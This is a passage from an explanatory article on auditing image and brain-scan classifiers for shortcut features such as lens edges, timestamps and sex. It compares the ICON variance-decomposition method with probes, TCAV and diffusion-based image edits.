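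In both tests, the researchers assumed that the true importance was zero because the artifact was absent from the training data. The network could not have learned the artifact as a shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still affect its output, for example by resembling a dark lesion. The researchers could have tested their assumption by comparing the clean network's output for the same photographs with and without a lens edge.

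### A sex shortcut in brain scans

The researchers also applied ICON to a network trained to distinguish people who binge drink from people who never do, using brain scans. The network was right 60.0 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. At its output, sex explained about 40 per cent of the variance, more than any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. A linear probe also detected sex, but drinking and several health-related concepts scored high too, so the probe did not show whether the network had found a real sign of binge drinking in the brain.

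Sex had a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking among the study's participants. When the researchers trained a new network on data without this correlation, its accuracy was only 53.3 per cent. About two-thirds of the accuracy above chance disappeared, which supports ICON's result. However, the new network could have learned different features from the original.

In a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed 77 per cent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 per cent to the 30 other concepts together. The probe ranked employment status highest after age. The researchers could not find test groups in which employment status was unrelated to age, but they could for six other concepts. In those groups, the network's average error changed by less than 0.07 years, so the network did not appear to depend much on using these concepts as proxies for age. After accounting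 for age and other highly ranked concepts, a separate statistical test found that the prediction was still related only to the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age, and not to employment status.

### Shared variance and the unexplained remainder

ICON avoids many false alarms by assigning shared variance to the strongest contributor. This assignment is a rule, not a finding about the network. When two labels are correlated, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which one should be credited with the variance they share.

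A layer with one activation shows what the rule can do. Suppose the activation is $h = m + b\,s$, where $m$ is the melanoma label and $s$ the lens label, both rescaled to variance 1, and $b$ is the lens's weight. If their correlation is $r$ and $b$ is between 0 and 1, ICON's share for the lens is

$$\frac{b^2(1 - r^2)}{1 + b^2 + 2br}.$$

If $b$ is greater than 1, the lens comes first and receives all the shared variance.

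| Weight of the lens, $b$ | Share if $r = 0.30$ (%) | Share if $r = 0.80$ (%) | Share if $r = 0.94$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 9 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 68 | 91 | 97 |

At a correlation of 0.94, a small change in the weight of the lens raises its share from 3 to 97 per cent. A network could give the lens 0.4 times the weight of melanoma and still have a share of only about 1 per cent, so the clean network's low share at that correlation is weak evidence by itself. Its low share at a correlation of 0.30 is much stronger evidence, because the same relative weight would have produced a share of 10 per cent. An auditor should choose images in which the artifact and the diagnosis are as close to independent as possible.

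The share of the score's variance that an artifact explains also depends on how common the artifact is. Suppose a timestamp appears in 1 per cent of the images and raises the melanoma score by two standard deviations. It explains only about 4 per cent of the variance, but it could change the diagnosis for many of the patients whose images have one.

ICON also measures how much variance a concept explains without intervening on that concept. Suppose a network relies on dark corners, which appear in most photographs with a lens edge. If dark corners are not on the list of concepts, ICON may attribute their effect to the lens. *ICON decomposition* describes the method as observational and recommends testing the concepts it identifies in other ways.

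A large unexplained share means that the list may be incomplete, although it does not identify what is missing. Probes and TCAV scores do not indicate whether the list is incomplete. The unexplained share can include an unlisted artifact, a concept that the layer represents non-linearly, or legitimate medical information, since melanomas differ in colour and shape in ways that a single class label does not describe.

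### Testing an audit on networks with known targets

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether audits could identify what a network had been trained to detect. They built a diffusion model with a separate setting for each of seven features that dermatologists look for. They then generated a series of images by raising one setting while keeping the others fixed, and recorded how a classifier's output changed.

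Their first attempt failed because a test network was confounded. They wanted it to detect a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, so they grouped images by quartiles of a predicted veil score. But nearly all the scores were close to zero, and the groups differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. Raising the vessel setting changed this network's output about four times as much as raising the veil setting. TCAV still identified the veil as the target, because its concept examples came from the same predicted scores.

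Rahman and colleagues then trained 16 networks on pairs of images that differed strongly in one feature and little in the other six. Editing the images identified the right target for all 16 networks, while TCAV did so for 11. The researchers attribute some of TCAV's failures to the last layers, where its score can only be 0 or 1.

A regression of each network's output on all the concept scores also found the right target in all 16 cases. But for actual melanoma classifiers, it ranked blood vessels first, while edits to the pigmentation setting had the largest effect. The matched images had removed most of the correlations between concepts, so they could not be used to test how well the regression works when concepts are correlated. The study did not test ICON, which also relies on regression, so ICON's success in simulations does not guarantee that it ranks correlated features correctly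 in real classifiers.

Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of images, but the edits changed the veil more than the pigmentation. The researchers trained another 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, and 13 per cent of the tests on them still gave a significant positive effect. After dividing each effect by the normal spread of the classifier's output, they found that pigmentation had about four times as large an effect in the melanoma classifiers as in those trained on shuffled diagnoses.

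Lens edges and timestamps are easier to edit than pigmentation because a simple program can insert them into real photographs. An auditor can add a timestamp to images of both melanomas and benign lesions, then compare its effect on the melanoma score with that of a meaningless mark of the same size and brightness. If only the timestamp raises the score, the network relies on it. The auditor must already suspect the timestamp to run this test, but ICON can help choose which artifacts to test.

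### Combining the results

An auditor can also erase the timestamp from a layer's activations to test whether the effect passes through linearly detectable information there. In the table, "yes" for an edit or erasure means that it changed the output clearly more than a suitable control did, either on average or for individual images.

| Linearly detectable? | Output changes when the input is edited? | Output changes when the concept is erased? | What the pattern supports |
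|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network uses the timestamp, probably through linearly detectable information at this layer. The conclusion is weaker if the erasure also removed correlated features. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network uses the timestamp, but the effect may pass through another copy (redundancy) or a non-linear encoding, or later layers may recover the information. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The erasure probably damaged other information. It may also have exposed two effects that normally cancel. |
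| Yes | No | No | The layer contains information about the timestamp, but the network probably does not use it on images like these. |
| No | Yes | No | The network may use a non-linear encoding, or the probe may have had too few examples. The edit may also have changed something besides the timestamp. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network responds to the edit, but the erasure adds little evidence. A linear eraser should have almost nothing to remove, so it may have caused damage. |
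| No | No | Yes | The erasure probably caused damage, and there is no good evidence of use. |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence of use on these images. The network might still respond to a timestamp of another size or in another position. |
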